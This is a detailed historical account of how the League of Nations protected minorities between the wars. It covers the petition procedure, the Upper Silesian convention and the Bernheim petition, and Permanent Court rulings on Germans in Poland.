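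Paderewski raised the matter again on 27 June. Wilson called his claim just but said it was too late to change the German treaty. The Italian foreign minister, Sidney Sonnino, suggested making Poland's duties depend on equal treatment of Poles in Germany. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, objected that each side would accuse the other of falling short and that extremists would use this to justify mistreatment. He advised Poland to appeal to the League and to keep its Germans contented, because "troublesome times might come". Wilson suggested that the League could demand fair treatment of Poles before admitting Germany. When the League admitted Germany in 1926, it did not extend Germany's minority obligations beyond Upper Silesia.

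### Romania and Yugoslavia refuse to sign

Romania's prime minister, Ion Brătianu, led the protests of the smaller states on 31 May. He said that Romania would accept any duties that all members of the League accepted. His government had meanwhile tried to deal with Jewish citizenship by decree. The Joint Foreign Committee lists a decree of December 1918, which Romanian courts declared unconstitutional, and its replacement of May 1919. This history gave the British delegation good reason to keep asking for a treaty article.

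On 10 September 1919 Romania and Yugoslavia refused to sign the peace with Austria because it committed them to accept minority treaties. Yugoslavia argued that Serbia was an old state and a victorious ally, and should not have to accept conditions on land it had held before the war. Romania's prime minister, Brătianu, resigned. In November the powers gave Romania an ultimatum that also covered its occupation of Hungary, and threatened to withdraw their diplomats from Bucharest. Both countries needed the settlement to confirm their large territorial gains, and they gave way in December.

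Yugoslavia and Romania won concessions. Yugoslavia had to provide minority schooling only in territory gained since 1 January 1913, although this still included Macedonia. Romania's treaty left out the Sabbath and school-committee clauses but kept the most important provision, Article 7, which automatically gave Romanian citizenship to Jews living in Romania who had no other nationality.

### A fair condition or a lesser sovereignty

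Supporters of the treaties could argue that no state had a right to acquire a province and its people on whatever terms it liked. Poland was receiving hundreds of thousands of Germans who had not asked to join it, and the powers that transferred them had some responsibility for what happened to them. Clemenceau added that years of hostility had estranged the peoples concerned, and he hoped the mere existence of the guarantee would help reconcile them. The promises were modest, and Poland's government said it intended to grant equality anyway.

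The states bound by the treaties replied that a sovereign government should answer to its own citizens. Poles had a particular reason to fear outside protectors, since Russia had cited the rights of religious minorities to justify intervening in Poland in the years before the first partition of 1772. The argument from territory also applied to states that the treaties did not bind. Italy gained South Tyrol, with over 200,000 German-speakers, in the same settlement and took on no minority obligations, although it was one of the five powers that imposed them on Poland.

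Clemenceau's principle is therefore a good defence of the Polish treaty but a poor one of the system as a whole. The stronger defence is the practical one that the great powers would not have signed a general clause, and without the special treaties the minorities of eastern Europe would have had no international protection. But the inequality gave every bound government a respectable reason to resent its obligations, even when its real aim was to escape them. In 1934 Poland refused to cooperate with the League's supervision until there was a general system for all states.

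## How a minority's complaint passed through the League of Nations

Members of the League Council were reluctant to use their right to raise a breach of the minority treaties. Arthur Balfour, the British representative, explained on 22 October 1920 that to protect a minority, a member would have to take on "the duty of accusing a State". It would risk a quarrel with another government for the sake of people who were not its own citizens. According to the United Nations study of 1947, no member ever opened a case before the Council in this way. *Role mateřských států v systému meziválečné ochrany národnostních menšin* (Scheu 2018), a Czech article on kin states, counts three state complaints between 1929 and 1932, all by Germany on behalf of Germans abroad.

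The Council therefore needed another way to receive complaints. On the day of Balfour's remark it adopted a report by Tommaso Tittoni of Italy, which let minorities, and states without a seat on the Council, send petitions. A petition only gave the Council information and did not oblige it to act. Three days later the Council decided that its president and two other members, known as a Committee of Three, would examine each petition.

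*Procedure Under the Minorities Treaties* (Stone, 1932) points out that the treaties do not mention petitions, these committees, or the Minorities Section, the League officials who prepared the cases. The Council made all the rules by its own resolutions, except for a rule of June 1921 that gave the accused state a chance to reply before the petition circulated. Poland and Czechoslovakia had pressed for that rule because they feared the new procedure, according to *Poland's Strategy to Neutralize the German Minority's Petitions* (Chałupczak, 2012).

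### From the village to the Committee of Three

If the Polish authorities closed a German school in a village near Poznań, a single parent, a group of parents or a German association could petition the League. Scheu notes that petitioners did not have to go through the Polish courts first, whereas applicants to today's European Court of Human Rights must first go through the domestic courts.

The Secretary-General, the League's chief official, checked the petition against five conditions that the Council had set in September 1923. The petition had to concern the protection of minorities under the treaties. It could not ask for the minority's separation from the state, come from an anonymous or unreliable source, use violent language, or repeat facts from another recent petition. If the Secretary-General accepted it, the accused state could challenge his decision before the Council's president.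 If he rejected it, the parents could only write a new petition without the faults. Council members did not see rejected petitions, as a British minister confirmed in Hansard (1931).

Poland then had three weeks to say whether it wished to comment. If it did, it had two months to send its observations, and the president could extend that deadline. The petition and the reply went to the members of the Council. Until 1923 they had gone to every member of the League.

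Delays could be much longer than these limits suggest. In January and March 1929, Ukrainians in Poland petitioned the League about the closing of their primary schools and the abolition of self-government. According to Hansard (1930), the British Foreign Secretary had received no official notice of the petitions by March 1930, and had copies only because a member of Parliament had just given them to him.

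A resolution of June 1925 barred the accused state, its neighbours and the minority's kin state from sitting on a Committee of Three. This made the committees more impartial, but it also left the decision to governments with little stake in the result. In the Poznań case, Germany could not sit on the committee, and the members might come from countries with no connection to either side.

The committee worked from the petition, the government's reply and a short report by the Minorities Section. Government representatives sometimes explained their case in person, but no committee ever heard a petitioner. The committees also never investigated on the spot or sent anyone to do so. Gilbert Murray, representing South Africa, had proposed local inquiries in 1921 without success. The committees met in secret and, according to Stone, kept no minutes.

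Scheu describes how governments broke the secrecy by passing news of a case to the petitioners they favoured. In 1924 Hungary's representative at the League, Zoltán Baranyai, warned his government that petitioners must not reveal in their letters to Geneva that they had such information.

A committee could refer the case to the Council or shelve it, but it usually had too little information to choose. It then negotiated privately with the government through the Minorities Section. Supporters of this method argued that a government would give way more readily in private, and that people who wanted to change the borders would exploit any public condemnation. A village might thus get its school back without a dispute between states. Cases took anywhere from one session to years.

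The committees were made up of politicians who, according to the United Nations study, considered not just the law but also how important the matter was, how tolerant the government had been and how loyally the minority had behaved. The treaties did not make a child's right to schooling depend on the politics of the community's leaders, so a committee that took loyalty into account made that right weaker in practice than it was on paper.

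### What changed in 1929

At first the League had no formal duty to tell petitioners what happened to their complaints, though it sometimes told them informally by word of mouth. Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister, wanted minorities to have their own standing in international law and to present petitions before the Council. In March 1929 the Council debated the procedure for three days. JTA's *League Postpones Change in Minorities Petitions Procedure to June* reports that the Council sided with Britain's Austen Chamberlain, who thought the existing arrangements generally satisfactory.

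The resolution of 13 June 1929 made modest changes. The Secretary-General had to tell petitioners if he rejected their petition, and had to publish yearly statistics. Committees could have five members in exceptional cases and could meet between Council sessions. When a committee shelved a case, it had to write to the other Council members explaining why. It also had to consider publishing the result, but could do so only if the accused government agreed. Petitioners still had no right to a hearing.

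### The accused state's seat on the Council

If a case reached the Council, the discussion and the documents became public. The accused state sat on the Council for the discussion, with the same rights as the other members, while the petitioners could only follow it from outside. One member, the rapporteur, studied the case and tried to negotiate a solution that the accused state would accept.

The accused state's acceptance was necessary because Council decisions had to be unanimous. Lawyers disagreed about whether a party to a dispute should have a vote, and in practice the Council excluded a party from voting only where a text expressly required it. Poland could therefore block any resolution against itself. The right to go to the Permanent Court offered a way around this, but only Germany ever used it.

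The Council could criticize a government and record that the government had broken its promises, though usually in mild terms. If the government then did not carry out what it had accepted, the minority could petition again. The Council could not impose sanctions for a breach. Szalayné Sándor, in *International Law in the Service of the Protection of Minorities*, identifies expulsion from the League as the only penalty the Council could threaten. For most governments, the realistic consequence of a breach was public embarrassment.

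### How many petitions got through

The League's official figures, which the United Nations study reprints, begin with the reform of 1929. The years run from June to May.

| Year | Received | Receivable | Concluded by a committee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1929–30 | 57 | 31 | 29 |
| 1930–31 | 204 | 73 | 32 |
| 1931–32 | 101 | 80 | 48 |
| 1932–33 | 57 | 37 | 37 |
| 1933–34 | 68 | 50 | 46 |
| 1934–35 | 46 | 35 | 37 |
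| 1935–36 | 19 | 13 | 51 |
| 1936–37 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| 1937–38 | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| 1938–39 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 585 | 338 | 298 |

Petitions often stayed open for more than a year, so the last column includes cases from earlier years. At least 40 of the 338 receivable petitions were still open when the series ended. In 1932–33, 53 committees from previous years were still at work.

Scheu reports that the League found 149 petitions receivable and rejected 306 in the years before the reform. Chałupczak cites another count of 525 petitions up to January 1931. Of these, 155 came from Poland, more than twice as many as from any other country. Germans in various countries sent 104, and Ukrainians sent 63.

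The League published totals but did not say which minorities had petitioned. When an MP asked for a breakdown of the 73 receivable petitions of 1930–31, Anthony Eden, then a junior minister, replied that the rules prevented him from supplying it (Hansard, 1932). Without a breakdown, that year's peak is hard to explain, although it coincided with the unrest in Eastern Galicia. The number fell to four in 1938–39. Germany had left the League in 1933 and Poland had stopped cooperating with its supervision in 1934, so many minorities had little reason to petition, and the fall does not show that governments were treating them better.

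Sources disagree about how many petitions reached the Council. Scheu gives 16 out of about 900 between 1920 and 1940, but figures from two Foreign Secretaries imply a higher total. Arthur Henderson reported in Hansard (1931) that the Council had already decided eight petitions under the ordinary procedure, and Eden stated in Hansard (1937) that 16 had reached its agenda in 1932–36 alone. Henderson separately counted another 32 from Upper Silesia, where a special convention allowed minorities to petition the Council directly.

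Scheu's total of 16 must leave out Upper Silesia, which had produced twice that number by April 1931. Eden did not say whether his figure included it. If it did, his figure and Scheu's could both be right. Otherwise, Eden's 16 and Henderson's eight make at least 24, and Scheu's total is too low, perhaps because it counts several petitions about one event as a single case. Eden seems more likely to have left Upper Silesia out, since he described all his other closed petitions as having gone through a Committee of Three. So between 16 and about 25 petitions from outside Upper Silesia probably reached the Council, at most about one in twenty of those the League had accepted.

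According to Eden's answer, about two-thirds of the 105 petitions received and decided in those five years ended with a finding that no breach had been established. In the rest, about 35, the petitioners got "some form of satisfaction", which could mean anything from a reopened school to a minor concession. A finding of no breach is weak evidence that none occurred, because nobody had heard the petitioners or visited the place. But if even half of the 35 concessions were substantial, private negotiation helped more people than the Council did.

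### The "pacification" of Eastern Galicia

In the summer of 1930 fires broke out on Polish estates in mainly Ukrainian Eastern Galicia. The Ukrainian Military Organization, an underground group, claimed responsibility for a campaign of sabotage. *Stanowisko ukraińskich środowisk politycznych w II Rzeczypospolitej wobec „pacyfikacji Galicji Wschodniej* (Wysocki, 2021), a Polish article on the Ukrainian response, shows how uncertain the authorities were about the extent of the campaign. In a report listing 180 incidents, the interior ministry firmly attributed only 14 to the group, presumed it was behind another 125, and could not say whether the remaining 41 were sabotage.

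From mid-September, police and army units moved through about 450 villages in what the government called a pacification. They beat villagers, some of whom died, and wrecked the property of Ukrainian co-operatives. The authorities also closed six Ukrainian schools and dissolved a scouting organisation with more than 6,000 members. They arrested 1,739 people, of whom only 211 went on trial, and the courts acquitted about a tenth of those. Most of the units went to places with no recorded fires or sabotage. Wysocki argues that the government's political aims before the November elections mattered more than the sabotage.

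The three main Ukrainian parties condemned both the saboteurs and the government's response. That autumn, their leaders and Archbishop Andrei Sheptytsky, head of the Greek Catholic Church, appealed to the Polish authorities without success. According to Hansard (1930), Henderson still had no information on 26 November that any Ukrainian petition had reached the League.

Petitions about the Ukrainians arrived, and in January 1931 the Council set up a committee. Henderson, the British foreign secretary, chaired it as president of the Council and chose the Italian and Norwegian delegates to join him, which Hansard (1931) describes as the usual procedure. But unlike the Germans, the Ukrainians had no kin state on the Council to argue for them.

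Meanwhile, Poland and the Ukrainians held talks, which failed. In June an MP claimed that Poland had refused to continue unless the Ukrainians withdrew their petitions. Henderson replied that Poland denied this and that the committee would have found such a condition "entirely inadmissible" (Hansard, 1931). On 18 September the committee decided to put the matter on the Council's agenda, as Eden told Parliament three days later. Hansard records no reasons for the decision.

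The Council adopted its report on 30 January 1932, sixteen months after the main raids began. According to Hansard's *Poland Ukrainian Casualties*, the Council regretted in the report that Poland had not found it possible to compensate certain Ukrainians. An MP asked whether the League had any power to ensure they were paid. Sir John Simon, the new Foreign Secretary, replied that this was a matter for the Council and that Britain had made its views known there.

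These petitions got further than almost any others, but they brought the villagers no compensation. Poland had a vote on the report, so the Council could hardly have ordered it to pay. The process did at least put Poland's conduct on the Council's public agenda. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine reports that other memoranda, about schools, the settlement of Polish veterans on Ukrainian land and the torture of political prisoners, never reached the Council. It attributes this to unsympathetic League officials and complicated rules. The rules certainly made rejection easy, but the secrecy makes the officials' attitudes hard to judge.

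British ministers remained reluctant to act on their own. In March 1933 they considered a private petition for autonomy in Eastern Galicia that had supporters in all the British parties. The government replied that it was not considering raising the question itself (Hansard, 1933).

### The United Nations' verdict of 1947

The United Nations Secretariat's study concluded that no state had subjected its minorities to "a regime of persecution" and that governments had on the whole respected minorities' rights, despite some abuses. As evidence of better relations, it noted that minority parties had served in governments, including German parties in Czechoslovakia until April 1938.

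This is hard to accept as a description of the whole period. The raids in Galicia were more than an isolated abuse, and in 1938 Romania began stripping many of its Jews of citizenship. The study was more convincing about causes. It gave most of the credit to the democratic governments of some of the states and to the influence of the great powers that had won the war, and concluded that the petition procedure had been useful but had not played the leading part. A minority in Czechoslovakia may therefore have been safe mainly because of how the country was governed.

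The study dismissed German complaints that the system was a sham, on the ground that Germany wanted its lost territory back and had no interest in contented minorities. The complaints could still be true even though Germany's motives were suspect. Poland also used petitions as a diplomatic weapon. According to Chałupczak, in 1931–32 its foreign ministry asked Poles in German Upper Silesia to prepare as many complaints as possible, to counter petitions from Germans in Poland. The number of petitions is therefore a poor measure of how badly states treated their minorities.

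People also disagreed about what success would mean. In 1925 Mello Franco, the Brazilian delegate, told the Council that the treaties were intended to prepare the way for "complete national unity" within each state. Many minorities wanted to keep their own schools and language for good. The Council could see a quiet minority as a sign of success while people in that minority felt they were losing what the treaty was meant to protect.

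Critics can point to individual failures, such as the uncompensated villagers in Galicia, but neither they nor the Secretariat could count the schools that governments left open for fear of a complaint. The best evidence that this fear restrained governments comes from the Polish foreign ministry's rules for handling petitions, which Chałupczak found in the archives. They committed the government to remove possible grounds for German complaints where conditions allowed, and to deal with the causes of complaints already made. The rules suggest that Polish officials took the prospect of a petition seriously enough to consider changing their conduct. But Poland also put administrative pressure on petitioners, which reduced the number of complaints without resolving the grievances behind them.

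## The Upper Silesian commission, 1922 to 1937

In Upper Silesia, minorities could take their complaints to an international official who lived in the region, heard witnesses and visited the scene. The region was Germany's second-largest industrial area, after the Ruhr, and most of its people spoke Polish or a related Silesian dialect. The Allies first meant to give all of it to Poland. According to Erpelding's *Local International Adjudication*, Britain then accepted Germany's argument that it could not pay reparations without the region, while France held to the original plan. Britain and France compromised on a plebiscite.

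On 20 March 1921, 59.6 per cent of voters chose Germany. The countryside split fairly neatly into Polish and German areas, but the towns and the industrial area did not, so no continuous border could follow the vote. Polish insurgents and German paramilitaries fought before and after the vote. When the occupying powers and then a committee of experts failed to agree on a line, the Allies handed the problem to the League Council. League officials under Jean Monnet drew a border through the industrial area, and the Allies accepted it in October 1921.

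Germany and Poland then had to negotiate rules for the divided region. Felix Calonder, a jurist and former president of Switzerland, chaired the talks and had a casting vote, which he never needed. The two states signed the convention on 15 May 1922. It had 606 articles, compared with 440 in the Treaty of Versailles, and a fifteen-year term that the Allies had set in advance.

The convention's section on minorities copied the main articles of the Polish minority treaty, including the League's guarantee, and added much more detail, with 37 articles on schools alone. Czechowska (2024), in *Konwencja genewska z 1922 r. a niemieckie prześladowania antyżydowskie na Górnym Śląsku*, emphasizes that the convention, unlike the treaty, bound Germany and Poland equally.

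### Opinions for minorities, binding awards for property owners

Each government set up a minorities office in its part of the region. The Mixed Commission in Katowice, on the Polish side, ranked above these offices. It had two German and two Polish members, whom their governments appointed and could instruct. The League Council appointed Calonder as the commission's president at the two governments' joint request, and he stayed for the full fifteen years.

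Anyone who lost property or other rights acquired before the partition could claim compensation from the Arbitral Tribunal in Beuthen, on the German side, without first going through the national courts. The Tribunal, under the Belgian lawyer Georges Kaeckenbeeck, also ruled on disputes over nationality and border permits when joint German-Polish bodies could not settle them. Conway notes in *The Arbitral Tribunal for Upper Silesia* that even the European Union's Court of Justice cannot decide a person's nationality in this way. The Tribunal's awards were binding, and a local court that referred a question about the convention to it had to follow its answer.

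Calonder had no such power over minority rights. According to *Mixed Commission for Upper Silesia* (Erpelding 2017), he had asked during the negotiations for the right to make "recommendations", but both governments feared that someone would later read a legal duty into the word and allowed him only "advisory opinions". Property owners, unlike the minorities, got enforceable protection, as German railway shareholders in Romania had forty years earlier.

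### How a complaint reached Calonder

If a headmaster in Katowice refused a German miner's daughter a place at the German school, the miner first had to complain to the local authorities, unless the case was urgent or they took unreasonably long. He then petitioned the Polish minorities office. If the office could not satisfy him, it had to forward the petition to Calonder and argue the authorities' side. He did not need a lawyer, and most petitioners let a minority association act for them. Calonder had approved this practice in 1923, reasoning that individuals often lacked the knowledge, money or time to defend their rights, or were too afraid.

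Calonder sent the miner the office's reply and held a private hearing in almost every case. He could question witnesses under oath, with penalties for perjury, and could inspect the school himself. The German and Polish members of the Commission read the files and gave their views, but had no vote. The hearing often produced a settlement. If it did not, Calonder wrote a reasoned opinion, and the office had twenty days to tell him whether and how the authorities had settled the matter. If the miner was still dissatisfied, he could appeal to the League Council.

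People in urgent need could go straight to Calonder. He based this faster route on an article that only allowed him to draw a government's attention to breaches of the convention. Minorities could also petition the Council directly, and it had to consider their petitions in public. Many of these petitions were about insults, single dismissals or school places, and in 1929 Germany and Poland agreed that the Council could send minor cases back to the local authorities.

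### The caseload and how far the governments complied

Germany and Poland brought only 18 disputes against each other. Germany filed 16 of them, about keeping German laws in force in the Polish part of Upper Silesia, and then withdrew, settled or abandoned them all. The Commission passed a formal resolution in only one case, a Polish complaint about imports of German coke.

Calonder received 2,283 minority petitions by the ordinary route and 1,180 by the fast route. The German minority sent 1,613 of the ordinary petitions, the Polish minority 522, and Jews in the German part of the region 148. Many petitions were collective, and Karch (2013), in *A Jewish “Nature Preserve”*, puts the number of people with grievances at more than 13,000. The region had about two million inhabitants. By contrast, the League's published figures for its minority procedure show 585 petitions in the ten years from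 1929.

Of the ordinary petitions, 1,929 (about 84 per cent) ended in a settlement, 227 remained unresolved and 127 led to formal opinions. The opinions were not binding, and Erpelding writes that the governments rejected many of them, but gives no count. The settlement rate probably makes the system look more effective than it was, because a petitioner who expected the authorities to ignore an opinion had good reason to settle for less than the convention guaranteed.

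Poland resisted most stubbornly over schools. The convention let people decide for themselves which nationality they belonged to, and many families spoke both languages. Germany expected these families to prefer the more prestigious German schools, while Poland wanted to count all bilingual children as Polish. Calonder repeatedly ruled for the parents when local authorities tried to reduce the number of German schools. Both governments accepted a compromise only in November 1934, after the dispute had gone to the Permanent Court twice. Under the compromise, the Commission supervised language tests.

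The Council did not always support Calonder either. When Poland refused to supply minority schools with bilingual forms, he found against it. Poland rejected his opinion, and on appeal the Council chose to rely on the goodwill of the Polish authorities.

Calonder had more success against violence, which both governments had some interest in stopping. In July 1922 armed civilians on both sides of the border were attacking minorities and driving them out. The Commission brought German and Polish officials together to return refugees, coordinate the police and prosecute the attackers. Calonder eventually persuaded both governments to open criminal proceedings over every offence he reported.

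### Did Calonder favour the Germans?

Many Poles doubted Calonder's impartiality. The Polish press criticized him for living at Świerklaniec, on the estate of a German aristocratic family whose head later became president of the Deutscher Volksbund, the main German minority association. The Volksbund brought cases before Calonder, who had to appear impartial, so the estate was a poor choice of home.

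The pattern of Calonder's cases is weaker evidence of bias. Germans sent 71 per cent of the ordinary petitions, so even a fair president would probably have found against Poland more often than against Germany. Many of the German petitions came from mass protests against Polish school laws, and the Germans in Poland were richer and more politically active than the Poles in Germany. Karch also found that in 1924 and 1925 Calonder worked behind the scenes for better language training for teachers in Germany's Polish schools, and pressed the German authorities to hire Polish-speaking officials.

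Poland had a better argument in the school dispute, because Calonder read the right to choose one's nationality very broadly. But the convention Poland had signed included that right, and in 1926 Calonder accepted that German schools could be limited to children who spoke German. Erpelding finds that no author seriously questions Calonder's impartiality.

### The Bernheim petition

About 10,000 Jews lived in German Upper Silesia. The convention protected them too, but until 1933 they had little need of it. On 7 April that year, over two months after Hitler took power, Germany passed a law to remove Jews from the civil service, and similar rules for lawyers and judges soon followed. The laws applied throughout the country, including Upper Silesia, where Germany had promised equality regardless of race or religion.

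Calonder protested that month, before any Jew had complained to him. The German foreign ministry held that Upper Silesia had only Polish and German minorities and no Jewish one. Polish diplomats, who had spent years answering German petitions, saw a chance to use the convention against Germany. They quietly suggested this to politicians and Jewish leaders in Paris and London. Czechowska traces these contacts in the Polish archives but cannot connect them to the petition that followed.

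Lawyers working with the Comité des Délégations Juives, an international Jewish organisation, drafted a petition and then looked for someone with the right to submit it. Franz Bernheim volunteered. He was a German Jew in his early thirties, born in Austria, who had worked in a department store warehouse in Gleiwitz. At the end of March the store had advertised that its staff was "free of Jews", and a month later Bernheim was out of work. He had since moved to Prague.

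The Comité submitted the petition on 17 May 1933. Most of it dealt with the anti-Jewish laws. It asked the Council to declare those laws void in Upper Silesia, restore the rights of the Jews there and have them compensated. The League received seven petitions about these Jews, but the Council considered only Bernheim's. Jews from outside the region had no right to complain under the convention.

On 26 May the German delegate, Friedrich von Keller, declared that Germany's laws did not affect its international obligations, and that any breach must be a mistake by junior officials. Nathan Feinberg, who helped submit the petition, writes in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Bernheim Petition* that Keller was trying to prevent a general debate, but one took place anyway. Seán Lester, the Irish delegate responsible for minority questions, based a report on Keller's declaration. It recommended that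 Germany reinstate people who had lost their work because they belonged to the minority, and that Bernheim's case go through the local procedure.

Keller rejected the report on 30 May. He argued that Bernheim had no real ties to Upper Silesia and could not challenge laws that had not affected him personally. According to Hansard (1933), the Council sent both points to three jurists, with Germany abstaining. The jurists decided that Bernheim could petition, and on 6 June the Council adopted a resolution based on Germany's declaration. Germany and Italy abstained.

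Several delegates condemned the persecution of Jews throughout Germany. Edward Raczyński of Poland argued that every human being was entitled to a minimum of rights, whatever their race, religion or language. But the convention gave the Council authority only over Upper Silesia, so its resolution did not help Jews in Berlin or Breslau.

### Fourteen months to a proclamation

At first the Jews of Upper Silesia gained little. On 30 September 1933 the German government wrote to the League that it had restored their rights, although Jewish congregations had been reporting continued persecution to Calonder all summer. Germany left the League in October, and petitioners could no longer appeal from Calonder to the Council, but the convention still bound Germany. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, then reported that the German government feared Britain and France would raise the matter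 at the Council's January session.

Calonder kept negotiating, and on 8 August 1934, at his suggestion, the head of the German province issued a proclamation suspending every provision against "non-Aryans" passed since 1 April 1933 and any passed in future. The authorities also exempted the region from the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which elsewhere reduced Jews to second-class subjects and forbade them to marry other Germans. Karch describes a mixed couple who petitioned that year and received permission to marry. Jews could still slaughter animals according to their religious rules, which was illegal in the rest of Germany, and officials acted against boycotts and the sale of the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

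Calonder settled Bernheim's case. The historian Mark Mazower, whom Karch quotes, writes that Bernheim received compensation. Calonder then handled 47 other petitions about dismissals of Jews. Sixteen led to reinstatement and 23 to settlements, some of them financial. The other eight had no result.

The Leo Baeck Institute, which preserves the history of German-speaking Jews, credits the petition with preventing the Nazis from applying anti-Jewish laws in the region until 1937. This account omits the fourteen months before the proclamation and many officials' reluctance to enforce it. For example, the police admitted approving an anti-Jewish demonstration in the summer of 1935. Even so, Erpelding judges that Jews there suffered markedly less social exclusion than elsewhere in Germany.

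### After 15 July 1937

Jewish organisations hoped that Poland would seek to extend the convention. Nahum Goldmann of the Jewish Agency raised an extension with a Polish diplomat in 1936, without success. The convention expired on 15 July 1937. At the closing ceremony, Calonder could only commend the minorities "to the generosity of their great and powerful States".

The German government briefly restrained the violence because it feared foreign opinion, but before the end of July Nazis were attacking Jewish shops and synagogues, and the anti-Jewish laws were in force. Adolf Eichmann, then an official in the SS security service, organised the arrest of Jewish leaders and the registration of the Jewish population. On 2 August Germany revoked Bernheim's citizenship. He had emigrated to the United States in 1934, and the Holocaust virtually destroyed the communities he had left. He lived in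 New York until his death in 1990.

More than 1,000 Jews in the region were Polish citizens. Karch notes that they kept better rights than German Jews after the convention expired, because the Polish consul spoke up for them. This advantage lasted until October 1938, when Germany expelled its Polish Jews.

### Why the convention achieved what it did

One explanation is reciprocity, since Germans lived under Polish rule and Poles under German rule. Estimates of how many people in Polish Upper Silesia considered themselves German range from 250,000 to 370,000. If Germany had openly broken the convention over 10,000 Jews, Poland would have had an excuse to stop honouring it towards the Germans. Germany still wanted protection for them after 1937, and at its insistence the two governments issued identical declarations on 5 November that year. The convention had been made mainly for Poles and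 Germans but had also protected Jews, whom the declarations left out.

Reciprocity could also have led to a cycle of retaliation. When towns on both sides obstructed theatre performances in the minority's language, Calonder ruled that one state's breach did not release the other from its duty. A resident official could also establish the facts and negotiate before a local quarrel became a dispute between governments. Germans in Poznań had the same government and kin state as those in Polish Upper Silesia, but no resident official. The comparison is imperfect because Germany owed Poland nothing in return for their treatment.

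The right of individuals to petition mattered most in May 1933, when it allowed Bernheim, who was safe in Prague, to make an accusation that governments preferred not to make. Even Poland, a party to the convention, wanted to keep its own role hidden.

Germany's wish to avoid a wider dispute explains Keller's declaration, but not everything that followed. The government waited fourteen months to carry out its promise. By then it had been out of the League for ten months, and the Council had less influence over it. Reciprocity and Calonder's persistence explain the proclamation better. The concession also required little of Germany, since it affected few people and would end within three years.

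Two men who had worked in the system disagreed about its value. Erpelding reports that Kaeckenbeeck, the president of the Tribunal, admitted the minorities had declined on both sides, but thought the convention had at least given the region a peaceful and lawful period of adjustment. Marek Korowicz, a former head of the Polish minorities office, wrote in 1946 that Germans and Poles could no longer live together and that the only answer was to move minorities to their own national states, which the Jews of Upper Silesia did not have in 1937.

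## What the Permanent Court decided about minority rights

The League Council could ask the Permanent Court of International Justice at The Hague for an advisory opinion on a dispute over minority rights, or a state with a seat on the Council could sue the accused government there. The minorities could do neither, because only states could appear before the Court.

A judgment in a lawsuit bound both sides. Advisory opinions were not binding, but according to the United Nations study, the Council followed every one it requested. The study counts five opinions on minorities and three lawsuits. Three opinions concerned Germans in Poland, one Poles in Danzig and one Greeks in Albania. Germany brought all three lawsuits, also on behalf of Germans in Poland, and only one ended in a judgment. The count leaves out the Court's opinions on treaties about moving populations, such as the one on the Greek-Turkish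 exchange. Latvia, Estonia and Finland had accepted only advisory opinions, so nobody could sue them.

### A law that did not mention Germans

From 1886 a Prussian state commission settled Germans on farms in the kingdom's Polish provinces. At the armistice in November 1918, some settlers had signed contracts for their farms but were not yet listed as owners in the land register. German officials later completed the transfers. Poland, which had taken over the provinces, refused to recognize these transfers and moved to evict the settlers under a law of 14 July 1920.

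In *The Permanent Court of Justice and the German Minority in Poland (1923–1934)*, Motta (2021) traces the case from a German petition of November 1921. A League committee advised Poland to suspend the measures, the Council repeated the advice, and a group of jurists concluded that the settlers should keep their land. Poland disputed their conclusion, and in February 1923 the Council referred the matter to the Court.

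The Polish law did not mention race. In German Settlers in Poland, its opinion of 10 September 1923, the Court held that the treaty required equality in fact as well as "ostensible legal equality", and the law's terms made clear that the people it would remove were Germans. The Court accepted that Prussia had put them there to make the region more German, but found that Poland could not reverse this with a discriminatory policy of its own. The missing entries in the register made no difference, because a settler with a signed contract already had a right to the land.

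The settlers' victory left them largely with a claim for money. The Council proposed full compensation for those whom Poland had not left in peaceful possession of their farms, and in September 1924 it approved an agreement between Germany and Poland. Around the same time, Poland dissolved the Deutschtumsbund, a German minority organisation, for alleged subversive links with Germany, and cited the minority's petitions to the League as evidence of disloyalty.

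### Who was a Polish national

Citizenship affected property as well as political rights, because Poland could liquidate the estates of people it counted as German nationals. The minority treaty gave Polish nationality to people born in the territory to parents who were habitually resident there. Poland argued that the parents had to be habitually resident both at the birth and on 10 January 1920, when the treaty came into force.

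The Council asked for an opinion despite Poland's formal opposition. Five days after the settlers' opinion, the Court rejected the second condition in Acquisition of Polish Nationality because it had no basis in the treaty. A man born in Poznań in 1890 to resident parents could therefore be Polish even if his parents had moved to Berlin before the war.

Poland accepted the principle but negotiated over how to apply it. Georges Kaeckenbeeck, the president of the Upper Silesian Tribunal, chaired talks that led to a convention in August 1924. The convention used the parents' residence at the time of birth as the test of citizenship, with exceptions for some families that had arrived after 1 January 1908 or had since emigrated. According to Motta, Poland did not concede citizenship in 112 individual cases until August 1929, when it also suspended the liquidation of those people's property.

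### Whether the state could test a child's language

Under the Upper Silesian convention of 1922, a parent could declare a child's language, and the school authorities could not verify or dispute the declaration. Many Polish families used this right to send their children to German schools, because Germans owned much of the local industry and a German education improved a child's prospects. In 1926, after a rush of applications, the Polish authorities held an inquiry and invalidated 7,114 enrolments. They rejected some because the parents did not attend the inquiry, and others because officials decided the children were not German.

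The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Access to German Minority Schools in Upper Silesia* (1931) reports that Calonder then gave an opinion against Poland. Poland rejected it, and the German minority association appealed to the Council. In March 1927 the Council arranged a compromise: a Swiss education expert would test the German of children whose cases seemed doubtful. The Council called this an exceptional measure and left the legal question open. That autumn Poland asked to apply the tests to another 735 children, and Germany decided to sue.

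Germany argued that a declaration merely expressed the parents' wish to use a German school, so there was nothing to check. Poland replied that it was a statement of fact about the child. On 26 April 1928, the Court agreed with Poland that a declaration was a statement of fact. Parents had to state what they believed to be true and had no unrestricted right to choose a school. But the Court agreed with Germany that the authorities could not verify or dispute the statement or put pressure on the parents. This favoured Germany in practice, because the parents' duty to tell the truth was hard to enforce without checks. The Court thought that official inquiries into nationality would do particular harm in Upper Silesia.

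In May 1928 parents applied to send 172 children who had failed the language test to German schools, and Poland rejected the applications. Calonder upheld the refusal as an exception, partly because the children could not have learned German in so short a time. When the same question arose over sixty children the following year, he ruled that Poland must admit them. Poland refused again, arguing that the test results were permanent, and in January 1931 the Council asked the Court whether Poland was right.

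The Court answered on 15 May, by eleven votes to one, that Poland could not use the old test results to keep a child out. The tests had covered only two school years, and a child who knew too little German in 1927 might have learned enough since. Many children in the region also spoke a local dialect, so a child could belong to the German minority without speaking literary German well.

Count Rostworowski, the Polish judge, dissented. He argued that the convention's basic promise was to teach minority children in their own language, and that the ban on checking let children who spoke only Polish into German schools. His objection had merit, since the Council and Calonder had both said that such children should not attend those schools.

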